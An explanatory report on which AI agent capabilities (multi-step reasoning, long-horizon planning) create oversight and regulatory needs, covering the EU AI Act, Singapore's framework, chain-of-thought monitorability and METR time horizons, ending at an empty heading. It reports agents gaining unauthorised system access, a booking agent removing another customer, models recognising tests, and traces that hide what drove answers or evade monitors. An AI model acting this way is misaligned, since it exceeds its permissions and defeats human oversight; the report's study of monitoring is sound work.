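# Which capabilities of AI agents create distinct oversight and regulatory needs

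## What an AI agent is, and what it means to oversee one

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. A chatbot only answers a question, while an agent asked to book a gym class opens the booking site, compares times, fills in the form and confirms the place. Companies now use agents to write software, serve customers and do routine office work. Many AI safeguards are designed on the assumption that a person reads the system's output before it has any effect. How far that assumption fails for agents depends on their capabilities: some reason through many steps or plan over long periods, some learn from what they encounter, and some act on databases, other people or physical objects. Lawmakers have only begun to work out which of these capabilities need their own oversight and rules.

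There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. One from 2023 excludes thermostats by requiring actions that keep contributing to a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Legal scholars tend to add limited human oversight to the definition. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), for example, describes an agent as pursuing complex goals independently and "with only limited human oversight". Needing little supervision is also part of why people buy agents, and the paper points out that effective oversight can be burdensome enough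 to undercut the reason for using one.

### The loop

Most current agents run on a large language model, which on its own produces text and nothing else. It becomes an agent when ordinary software around it runs a loop. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, an experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues retell. One pass through such a loop might go like this:

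1. A person gives the instruction: stock what employees want, set prices, make a profit.
2. The model writes a plan, for example to find out which drinks people ask for, look for a supplier and compare costs.
3. The model writes a tool call. A tool is a function an agent can call to read from or change something outside the model, and the call is a piece of text in a fixed format that names the tool and its inputs. The surrounding software recognises the format and runs the function, here a search for wholesalers.
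4. The software adds the result, a list of wholesalers and prices, to the text that the model reads.
5. The model reads everything so far and writes the next step, which is either another tool call or a message that the task is complete.

The loop can run a few times or thousands of times, and each pass starts from the results of earlier ones. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees liked, but it lost money over the month, partly because it kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that the failure did not lie in any single wrong output. A supervisor who saw only one discount might well have allowed it.

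The parts of an agent follow from the loop. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the model, its trained ability to plan, instructions, memory, tools, and protocols. The instructions include standing text about the agent's role and limits as well as the task. Memory holds information for the model to use, either briefly or long term. Tools let the agent act, and protocols are standard formats for exchanges with tools and other agents. Version 1.5 added two more core components, controls on the agent and a log of its actions.

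A requirement for human approval is more reliable when software enforces it than when it is only written in the prompt. The software can hold a payment between the tool call and its execution until a person approves it. Such a stop is a checkpoint, a point at which an agent must wait for approval. An instruction to "ask before paying" is text that the model may not follow. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant agent, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible, since guardrails in the prompt can be bypassed or "forgotten".

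### Capability, autonomy and action space

Capability, action space and autonomy are different things, though discussions of agents often conflate them. Capability is what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it. An agent's action space is the set of actions it has both the permission and the tools to take, so an agent that can only read a database has a smaller action space than one that can also write to it. Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without asking a person. It depends heavily on how detailed the instructions are and how often someone must approve a step, so it is partly a design choice.

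IMDA separates action space from autonomy but also calls action space "capabilities", which blurs the difference between what an agent's owner meant to allow and what the agent is able to do, which can be much more. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports that an agent in Australia, assigned to book a gym class, found a flaw in the gym's software and took another customer off the waiting list. Presumably nobody had meant to let the agent remove other customers, but it was able to do so.

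Capability and autonomy can also vary independently. Suppose a software team uses two agents. The first runs on the most capable model on the market and can browse the web and modify files, but a programmer approves each step, an arrangement that IMDA places at the low end of autonomy. The second runs on a model that cannot write a decent program, but the team has told it to keep the servers' disks from filling up, to use its own judgement about which files to delete, and not to wake anyone. The second agent has far more autonomy, and is probably more likely to cause the team problems. A manager could reverse the arrangement in an afternoon by changing settings, without making either model more or less capable.

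Capability and autonomy are not fully separate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and an agent that gets stuck at every second step cannot work alone, whatever its settings. Capability therefore limits how much autonomy makes sense. But they also observe that autonomy rises only as outside direction and oversight become rarer or weaker, and people decide how much of either to give up.

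A very capable AI system can be harmless if its action space is small. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as having complete mastery of its game but no means of affecting anything except who wins. The same model can have a very different profile once a developer connects it to other tools or puts it in another environment. The extreme case is the computer use agent, whose main tool is an entire computer with a browser, so it can take any action that a person could take by clicking and typing. A bank or hospital therefore needs to know more about an agent than it can learn from a safety test of the underlying model alone.

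### Oversight, evaluation and regulation

Oversight means that people, or tools working for them, watch an agent and can correct or stop it. Both parts are necessary, because someone who only receives a log the next morning is too late to intervene, and someone with the power to stop an agent needs to know when to use it. Gardhouse and colleagues set the standard as real-time monitoring with the power to override the agent where necessary.

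Evaluation means testing what an agent can do and how it behaves, before or after release. Testers can evaluate a chatbot mostly by comparing its answers with what a good answer would look like, but agents need more than that. Chee describes a starter kit for testing agents that IMDA launched on 14 October 2026. It covers both whether an agent reached the right outcome and how it got there: which tools it used, what information it accessed, what it decided and whether it kept to its permissions. The agent in the gym booking example could have passed a test that checked only whether the user had a place in the class.

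Regulation determines who must carry out oversight and evaluation, and what happens if they don't. But rules can exist without either being done. The EU AI Act requires suppliers of certain systems to design them so that people can oversee them, and requires users to assign competent staff to oversee them. However, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not clearly require users to implement the supplier's oversight measures. An agent could therefore come with every necessary control, pass its tests, and then run with most of those controls switched off.

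### When a capability creates a need of its own

A hospital's purchasing office might use a chatbot to answer staff questions, such as which gloves meet a given specification or how many boxes of syringes are in the store. The chatbot answers from the catalogue and stock lists the office has supplied. It cannot order anything, and a purchasing clerk reads every answer before acting on it. If the chatbot writes 400 boxes where the list shows 40, the clerk can notice the error, check the shelf or ask again.

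The clerk who reads a chatbot's answers is a decent safeguard. This also suggests a test for any capability: it creates a distinct need if it makes an otherwise adequate safeguard fail. IMDA gives a supply-chain example in which a model makes up an inventory figure and later steps reorder far too much or too little stock. A chatbot could make up the same figure, but the hospital clerk would read it before placing an order. An agent that places orders itself may act before anyone reads the figure. Better knowledge of drug names would create no distinct need, because the clerk would still read the answers and would have less to correct.

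IMDA describes the risks of agents as familiar, because agents inherit the weaknesses of ordinary software and of language models. This view is consistent with the test, since a familiar error can still get past a safeguard that used to catch it.

The safeguard may not have been adequate even with the chatbot. A clerk who has seen two hundred correct answers may stop reading closely, in which case the safeguard was failing before any new capability was added. A failed safeguard must be replaced, but that doesn't necessarily take a new law, because existing duties may already require someone to provide the replacement. Singapore's government takes roughly this position. Elysia Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026) reports that Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How told Parliament on 7 October 2026 that agents create new dimensions of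 risk but that existing guidelines and regulations apply to them. The minister added that the government was reviewing how to adapt and strengthen its frameworks for systems with more autonomy, so its position may change.

### The EU AI Act, its Code of Practice and Singapore's framework

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, in force since 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, from prohibited practices such as social scoring to systems with minimal or no risk. Most of the Act's substantive duties concern high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU product rules, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, including education and employment. The duties fall on the provider, who supplies a system, and the deployer, who uses it under their own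 authority. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. However, draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. On 29 June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to a law that delays them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products (Council of the EU, *Timeline*). The European Commission explained that technical standards should be ready before the rules start to apply. The law entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Other parts of the Act took effect on schedule. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI (Xinhua,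 *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). That notice is probably the main thing the Act requires of the hospital's chatbot, whose work lies outside the eight areas.

The Code of Practice covers the general-purpose AI models on which agents are built. These models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build them into many different systems. The Code, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers of these models to show that they meet their duties under the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all these providers, and its safety and security chapter applies only to the few with the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.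 That chapter requires providers to test how a model behaves with tools and as part of a larger system, and to assess four risks in every case: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. The duties under the Act are binding. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

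Singapore's framework is voluntary too, but its drafters wrote it for agents from the start. It addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It launched on 22 January 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), which summarises the advice under four headings: limit the risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and equip users to act responsibly. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. That version added the new core components, risks from several agents working together, and more advice on keeping human approvers attentive.

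## Multi-step reasoning: what the written steps show and what they hide

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers or calls a tool. Someone who asks for 47 × 36 may see only the answer, 1,692, while the trace contains 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, then the sum. Traces for hard problems can run to tens of thousands of words.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and spends roughly the same amount of computation on each. A hard problem may need more computation than one token gets, so writing out the steps helps. The model can write down a partial result, read it when producing the next token, and carry on from there, much as a person does with pencil and paper.

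Developers train models to do this well through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Models learn in this way to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September.

A model's ability can still rise after training, even though its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. A user can choose a higher effort setting so that the model writes a longer trace, or software can collect many answers to the same question and keep the most common one. The computation for this sometimes costs about as much as a small training run, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI at the time of use.

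### A test result holds for one reasoning budget

A test score measures a model at the reasoning budget the tester allowed. A tester might allow 2,000 tokens per problem and find that an agent cannot break into a test network. If a customer later allows the same model 200,000 tokens, the tester has not examined what it can do at that budget. OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound because longer runs or different software around the model could bring out more.

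*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (March 2025) points out that many methods for using extra computation reach a plateau, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the computation might waste most of it. But it also includes results from the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, in which a 10,000-fold increase met no plateau. Testers therefore can't assume that performance has levelled off and have to measure it at several computation budgets, ideally up to the highest that customers can select. Testers should publish the effort setting, token limit and number of attempts with the result, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a later deployment falls inside the tested range.

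Models sometimes recognise a test and may then behave differently. How often they recognise one can also vary with the reasoning budget. The evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra wrote about being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum.

### Training-compute thresholds

The EU AI Act uses training computation to identify the most capable general-purpose models. If a model's training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic additions and multiplications), the Act presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice applies to these providers.

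Under Recital 111 of the Act, computation counts if it is used to improve the model before deployment, including through pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines for model providers take the same approach. Running a model to produce training data therefore counts, but running it to answer customers does not. A model whose training took 8 × 10^24 operations stays below the threshold however long it reasons when answering.

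This is the gap that worries *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*: with enough computation at the time of use, a model below a threshold might become as powerful as those above it. One possible repair is to count both kinds of computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms:

score = a × log(training computation) + b × log(computation at use)

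The weights a and b determine how much a tenfold increase in each is worth. If they are equal, a model with a tenth of the training computation can make up the difference by using ten times as much computation on a task. The proposal includes a warning that the formula is imperfect. It is also hard to apply in practice, because a provider knows the training total at release, but computation during use depends on the customer and the task. The same model could therefore be above the threshold in one use and below it in another.

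*Beyond Training* summarises the emerging view in the research literature that training thresholds are useful as a first screen but can't be the whole regime. That seems right for the EU rule, which already lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on grounds that include benchmark results and the number of users. But the Commission would need test results at high reasoning budgets to spot such a model.

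### What an overseer gains from a trace

With an ordinary chatbot, an overseer can check only the answer. A trace adds a record of how the model arrived there, which an auditor can study after something has gone wrong and which can also give early warning. If an agent told to free disk space writes that the backups are the largest files and nobody seems to use them, a monitor can stop the agent before it deletes them. The monitor is often another AI model, partly because traces are long and dense and arrive faster than people can review them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this difficulty.

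OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that could read traces. Longer traces also made models easier to monitor. Actions alone can be ambiguous. If a model does badly on a safety test, its answers don't show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose, but its trace might.

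*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which agents inside OpenAI gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026). That is the company's own judgement about its safeguard, but it fits the test results.

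### Whether the trace matches what drove the answer

A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Testers commonly check this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a note that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the testers check whether the trace mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) made it widely known that traces often omit such hints. The models in that study revealed the hint in only 1–20% of cases, according to a later summary in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026).

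Davies and Bearman call this failure post-hoc rationalisation, meaning that the model has in effect settled on an answer before it writes the text that justifies it. Sometimes the model instead needs to write something in order to compute, but the words don't describe the computation. Testers can look for these problems by interfering with the trace, and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several methods from earlier work, including inserting mistakes and replacing the text with meaningless filler. If the model gives the same answer after a tester puts a wrong sum into its working, the sum probably played no part in the answer. A trace could also carry information in its exact wording that a reader cannot see, so testers paraphrase the trace and check whether performance drops.

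The hospital's purchasing agent now compares bids and writes out its reasons. For an order of gloves, it recommends the second of three suppliers and cites delivery time. The clerk can confirm the delivery time but can't tell from a stock list whether it determined the recommendation. A line in the supplier's letter, "trusted by leading hospitals", may have influenced the agent instead. To test this, the clerk can delete that line, shuffle the bids and rerun the comparison several times, because results vary. If the recommendation changes, the written reasons omitted something that influenced it.

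Later measurements vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 study of 12 models with openly available weights, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did, which matches the paper's own tests on 16 frontier models. The rise from 1–20% is not evidence of progress, because the models and tests differ. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) shows that the result also depends on the classifier, the program that decides whether a trace acknowledges the cue.

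OpenAI ran a broader set of tests on Astra. After Astra finishes a task, the testers ask another model, the monitor, about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint changed its answer or whether it cheated on a coding problem. The monitor sees only the trace, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Its score is the share of cases with the behaviour that it flags, multiplied by the share of cases without the behaviour that it does not flag. A monitor that gets 90% of the first group and 80% of the second right scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores zero.

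Monitors that saw only the trace scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. Much of the drop came from short or empty traces, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, though it didn't close everywhere. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while the trace gave a reason that looked independent of that opinion. But Astra's final answers to those questions acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so an overseer who trusted the trace over the answer would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

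Models can also solve harder problems without written steps than they used to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how hard a competition mathematics problem Astra could solve this way. It expressed the result as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6. AISI warned that the estimate might be too high if some of the problems had appeared in Astra's training data. AISI's December report puts the figure at about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 for earlier models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). An overseer may therefore find no reasoning to read in the trace for a task within that range.

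In May 2026, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". This seems to be partly a result of ordinary progress. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models that predict text better can also do more without written steps, and they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

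Results from other developers are less bleak. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's internal tests still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind considers its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, but still describes the traces as legible and informative. Training may also restore some monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for traces that carry information about its own output. The method improved monitorability in all three test models whose traces had become less informative. It is unclear whether it would work as well on a model like Astra.

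### Proposals to keep and disclose traces

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that readable traces were a safety opportunity that developers could easily lose. They asked developers to consider how design decisions affect monitorability, while accepting that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed. OpenAI later committed to reporting monitorability in the system cards of its frontier reasoning models for as long as it remains an important part of the company's safety strategy. It did so in the Astra card, and the results were unfavourable. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

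Davies and Bearman want developers to publish the same set of indicators for every model:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw traces and check relevant details of the model's architecture
- how easily a person can follow the traces, on a scale from 0 to 4
- how the model scores on several kinds of faithfulness test
- what share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much better a monitor does with the trace than with actions alone

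They checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026. No company had reported every item on the list, but each item had been reported by at least one of them, so it is evidently possible to produce the information. The companies are still hard to compare because each uses its own tests.

Developers have good reasons not to publish raw traces. Competitors could train their own models on them, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to governments, accredited researchers and independent evaluators. Several developers have already given METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to raw traces under agreed terms for a pilot risk assessment. Information about architecture is more sensitive. Anthropic would generally seek to share what is highly relevant to a risk assessment,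 but it has warned of inadvertent leaks.

The burden on companies is harder to deal with. Those that already write long safety reports can easily publish a few more numbers, but keeping the traces useful may demand more of them. A model that reasons in internal numbers, without turning each step into words, could be faster and more capable, so a developer that gives up those gains may lose ground to one that doesn't. Davies and Bearman hope that shared disclosure will reassure each company that its competitors are also holding back. They acknowledge that Astra is a problem for that hope, because OpenAI disclosed the decline, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway. OpenAI argued that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security and safety limits, and said it would not accept further decline beyond a limit without new ways to demonstrate good behaviour.

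O'Keefe and Winter argue more firmly that gains in capability must not reduce scrutability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends research and standards but allows for exceptions. For example, training a model directly on its reasoning steps might make it safer but make the trace less useful as evidence. Disclosure would let outsiders see when a developer had made that tradeoff, although it wouldn't prevent bad ones.

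A written trace can also give false reassurance. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A fluent trace could make such people less careful than they would be with no trace at all. Guan and colleagues argue in *Monitoring monitorability* (2025) that, for most practical purposes, a trace need not be fully faithful as long as a monitor can use it to identify the behaviour that matters. This is convincing when the trace reveals a problem. If an agent writes that it will delete the backups, there is good reason to stop it, whatever else the trace omits. But a trace that shows no problem is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, and an approval process that treats it as clearance relies on the use of traces that the experiments support least.

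### Traces and the right to explanation

A trace may seem to provide the explanation that people have a right to under Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed areas, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because the right covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before the rules for those systems start to apply in December 2027.

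The explanation concerns an organisation's decision, while a trace concerns one model's work on one task. Suppose an employer uses an agent to rank job applications. A rejected applicant would need to know that an AI system did the ranking, that a recruiter looked only at the top twenty, and that a missing licence counted heavily against them. The trace might mention the licence, but it wouldn't contain the recruiter's cut-off. It might well contain other applicants' personal details.

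The employer also couldn't safely copy the relevant passage into a letter. If something other than the missing licence lowered the ranking, the employer would be giving a false explanation in good faith. It could instead use the trace as a lead and test it by adding the licence to the application, running the ranking again several times and seeing whether the result changes. This test requires the original inputs, the same version of the model and the same reasoning budget, so the employer has to keep a record of all three.

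The employer, as the deployer, has the duty to explain but may not have the raw trace, because the provider often keeps it and passes on only a summary. When AISI tested Astra through the interface that customers use, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

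## Long-horizon planning: accumulated errors, unintended means and tests that take too long

A reasoning trace can help an overseer judge one decision, but a long plan may contain hundreds. The agent divides a goal into parts, puts them in order and changes the order as results come in. Moving a company's records to new software, for example, might take a thousand steps over two weeks. Most of those steps build on earlier ones, and nobody reads them all. Spot checks fail here because a supervisor can look at twenty steps, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still know little about whether the plan will work.

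### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the whole task. Suppose also that errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. A task with n steps then succeeds with probability p^n:

| Chance of getting one step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
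| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right completes only 0.7% of 500-step tasks. If the agent, a person or software that checks its work catches and repairs nine errors in ten, lasting errors fall from 1 step in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the success rate rises to 61%. Programmers get much of this benefit from automatic tests, which fail when the code is wrong, but no comparable test exists for a marketing plan.

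The same formula gives a first estimate of how far apart checkpoints can be. If a company wants a 90% chance that the work since the last checkpoint contains no error, it can allow at most ln(0.9) / ln(p) steps between checkpoints. That is 10 steps for an agent that gets 99% of steps right and 105 for one that gets 99.9% right. A 500-step task would need about 50 reviews for the first agent and five for the second, so the error rate largely determines whether close supervision is practical. The estimate optimistically assumes that reviewers find every error.

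Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose 100 agents each carry out a 100-step stock count, and one of them mistakes boxes for single items at the start and gets every step wrong. Overall, 99% of steps are right, but 99 of the 100 counts are perfect, while the formula predicts 37. When errors cluster, more runs succeed than the formula predicts, but the failures are much worse. Agents are also less likely to correct clustered errors, because an agent that checks its work against the same misread figure will find no discrepancy.

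Steps also differ in difficulty and importance. If a task consists of 499 routine steps and one hard judgement, its chance of success is roughly the chance of getting the judgement right. Many errors, such as paying slightly too much for one item, don't make the task fail.

For these reasons, reviews help most right after a step that much later work depends on, such as a forecast or an interpretation of the instructions, and before any action that is hard to undo. A company shouldn't schedule them only by the number of steps completed. Periodically checking the plan against the outside world also helps, since a plan can be internally consistent and still be wrong.

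The hospital's purchasing agent now runs a three-month supply plan. It estimates from last month's figures that the wards use 300 boxes of gloves a week, but an outbreak had raised demand, and they normally use 200. Every weekly order matches the plan, so a clerk who only compares orders with the plan will approve all thirteen and leave the hospital with 1,300 surplus boxes. Questioning the forecast before the first order would prevent the surplus, and counting the stock after two weeks would limit it to 200 boxes.

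### How METR measures the length of a task

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent often finishes them several times faster.

METR measures the length of a task by timing hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They have about five years' experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Because these professionals have never seen the project before, METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would probably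 need less time.

METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. It can take this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply the curve falls. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a b of about 0.8. If the same curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

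*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, found that an agent's 80% horizon is typically about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If an agent had the same small, independent chance of failing in every minute of a task, the gap would be narrower, with the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon. The gap is probably wider because tasks that take people the same time are not equally hard for an agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

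A company can't decide how closely to watch an agent from the published horizon alone, because the same horizon applies whether its task is one the agent always completes or one it always fails. In the first case the company may need few checks, and in the second it shouldn't use the agent at all. It can find out which case applies only by testing the agent on its own work.

### The 2026 estimates and where the measure runs out

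Horizons grew so quickly in the first months of 2026 that METR's tasks could barely measure them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about twelve. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March considered that much too low. However, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", as the newsletter Understanding AI reported.

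The measurements are noisy because testers need tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes to locate a horizon, and they were running out of tasks that agents fail. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. When METR (2026) introduced the suite in January, people had also been timed on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) found in March that the results were becoming more sensitive to the analysis. Correcting one mistake in the statistical model cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

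*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is METR's update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months. Most of the human times in METR's new task suite are estimates, so the working-week figure is less certain than the figures from a year ago.

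Outside analysts have more confidence in the trend than in the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

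It is unclear how far these results carry over to ordinary work. METR's original tasks have clear instructions, and software can score them. The November update added tasks that call for judgement, and agents did worse on them. In one, models designed new tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models such as Opus 5.5 still reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

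Results from companies' own work are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to compare real and projected horizons at 80% success. The projections were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI saw in its own work, which Faisal puts at about 16 minutes after an adjustment, and 41 times as long as Google's nine minutes. Naam is an investor arguing for a position, and the projections convert scores on a general capability index into METR horizons, which adds error. Even so, a company that let an agent work alone for a week because of METR's headline number would be taking a considerable risk, unless its work closely resembled METR's tasks.

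### Why week-long work is slow and costly to test

Measuring long tasks properly takes a great deal of human time. If an evaluator wants 30 tasks that each take a person a 40-hour week, and has three people complete each one to time it, that is 3,600 hours of skilled work, not counting attempts by people who give up or fail. The evaluator may also have to replace some tasks when the next model completes them all.

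Testing the agent is quicker but still slow. METR's usual evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to review runs in which the agent may have cheated. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time at one kind of task, a tester needs about 300 runs in a row without a failure. If each run takes a day, that is 300 days of computer time, although many runs can happen in parallel.

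Evaluators seldom have time for long tests before a release. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days that September, used five tasks, and called the result a preliminary evaluation.

Some work can't be hurried. If an agent plans a three-month advertising campaign, the sales figures arrive after three months, however fast the agent writes. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so by the time anyone had finished such a trial of the older model, many users would have moved to the newer one. Testers can simulate the three months in an afternoon, but they have to invent the customers, who will probably be more predictable than real ones.

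Part of the testing therefore has to happen while the agent is in use. A company could start with plans that last one day, compare the outcomes with the agent's forecasts, and allow longer plans as the evidence grows. It would have to start again, at least partly, each time it changed the model. This is slower than certifying the agent at release, but it tests the agent on the company's own tasks and customers, which no outside evaluator can fully reproduce.

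### Long tasks and Article 15 of the EU AI Act

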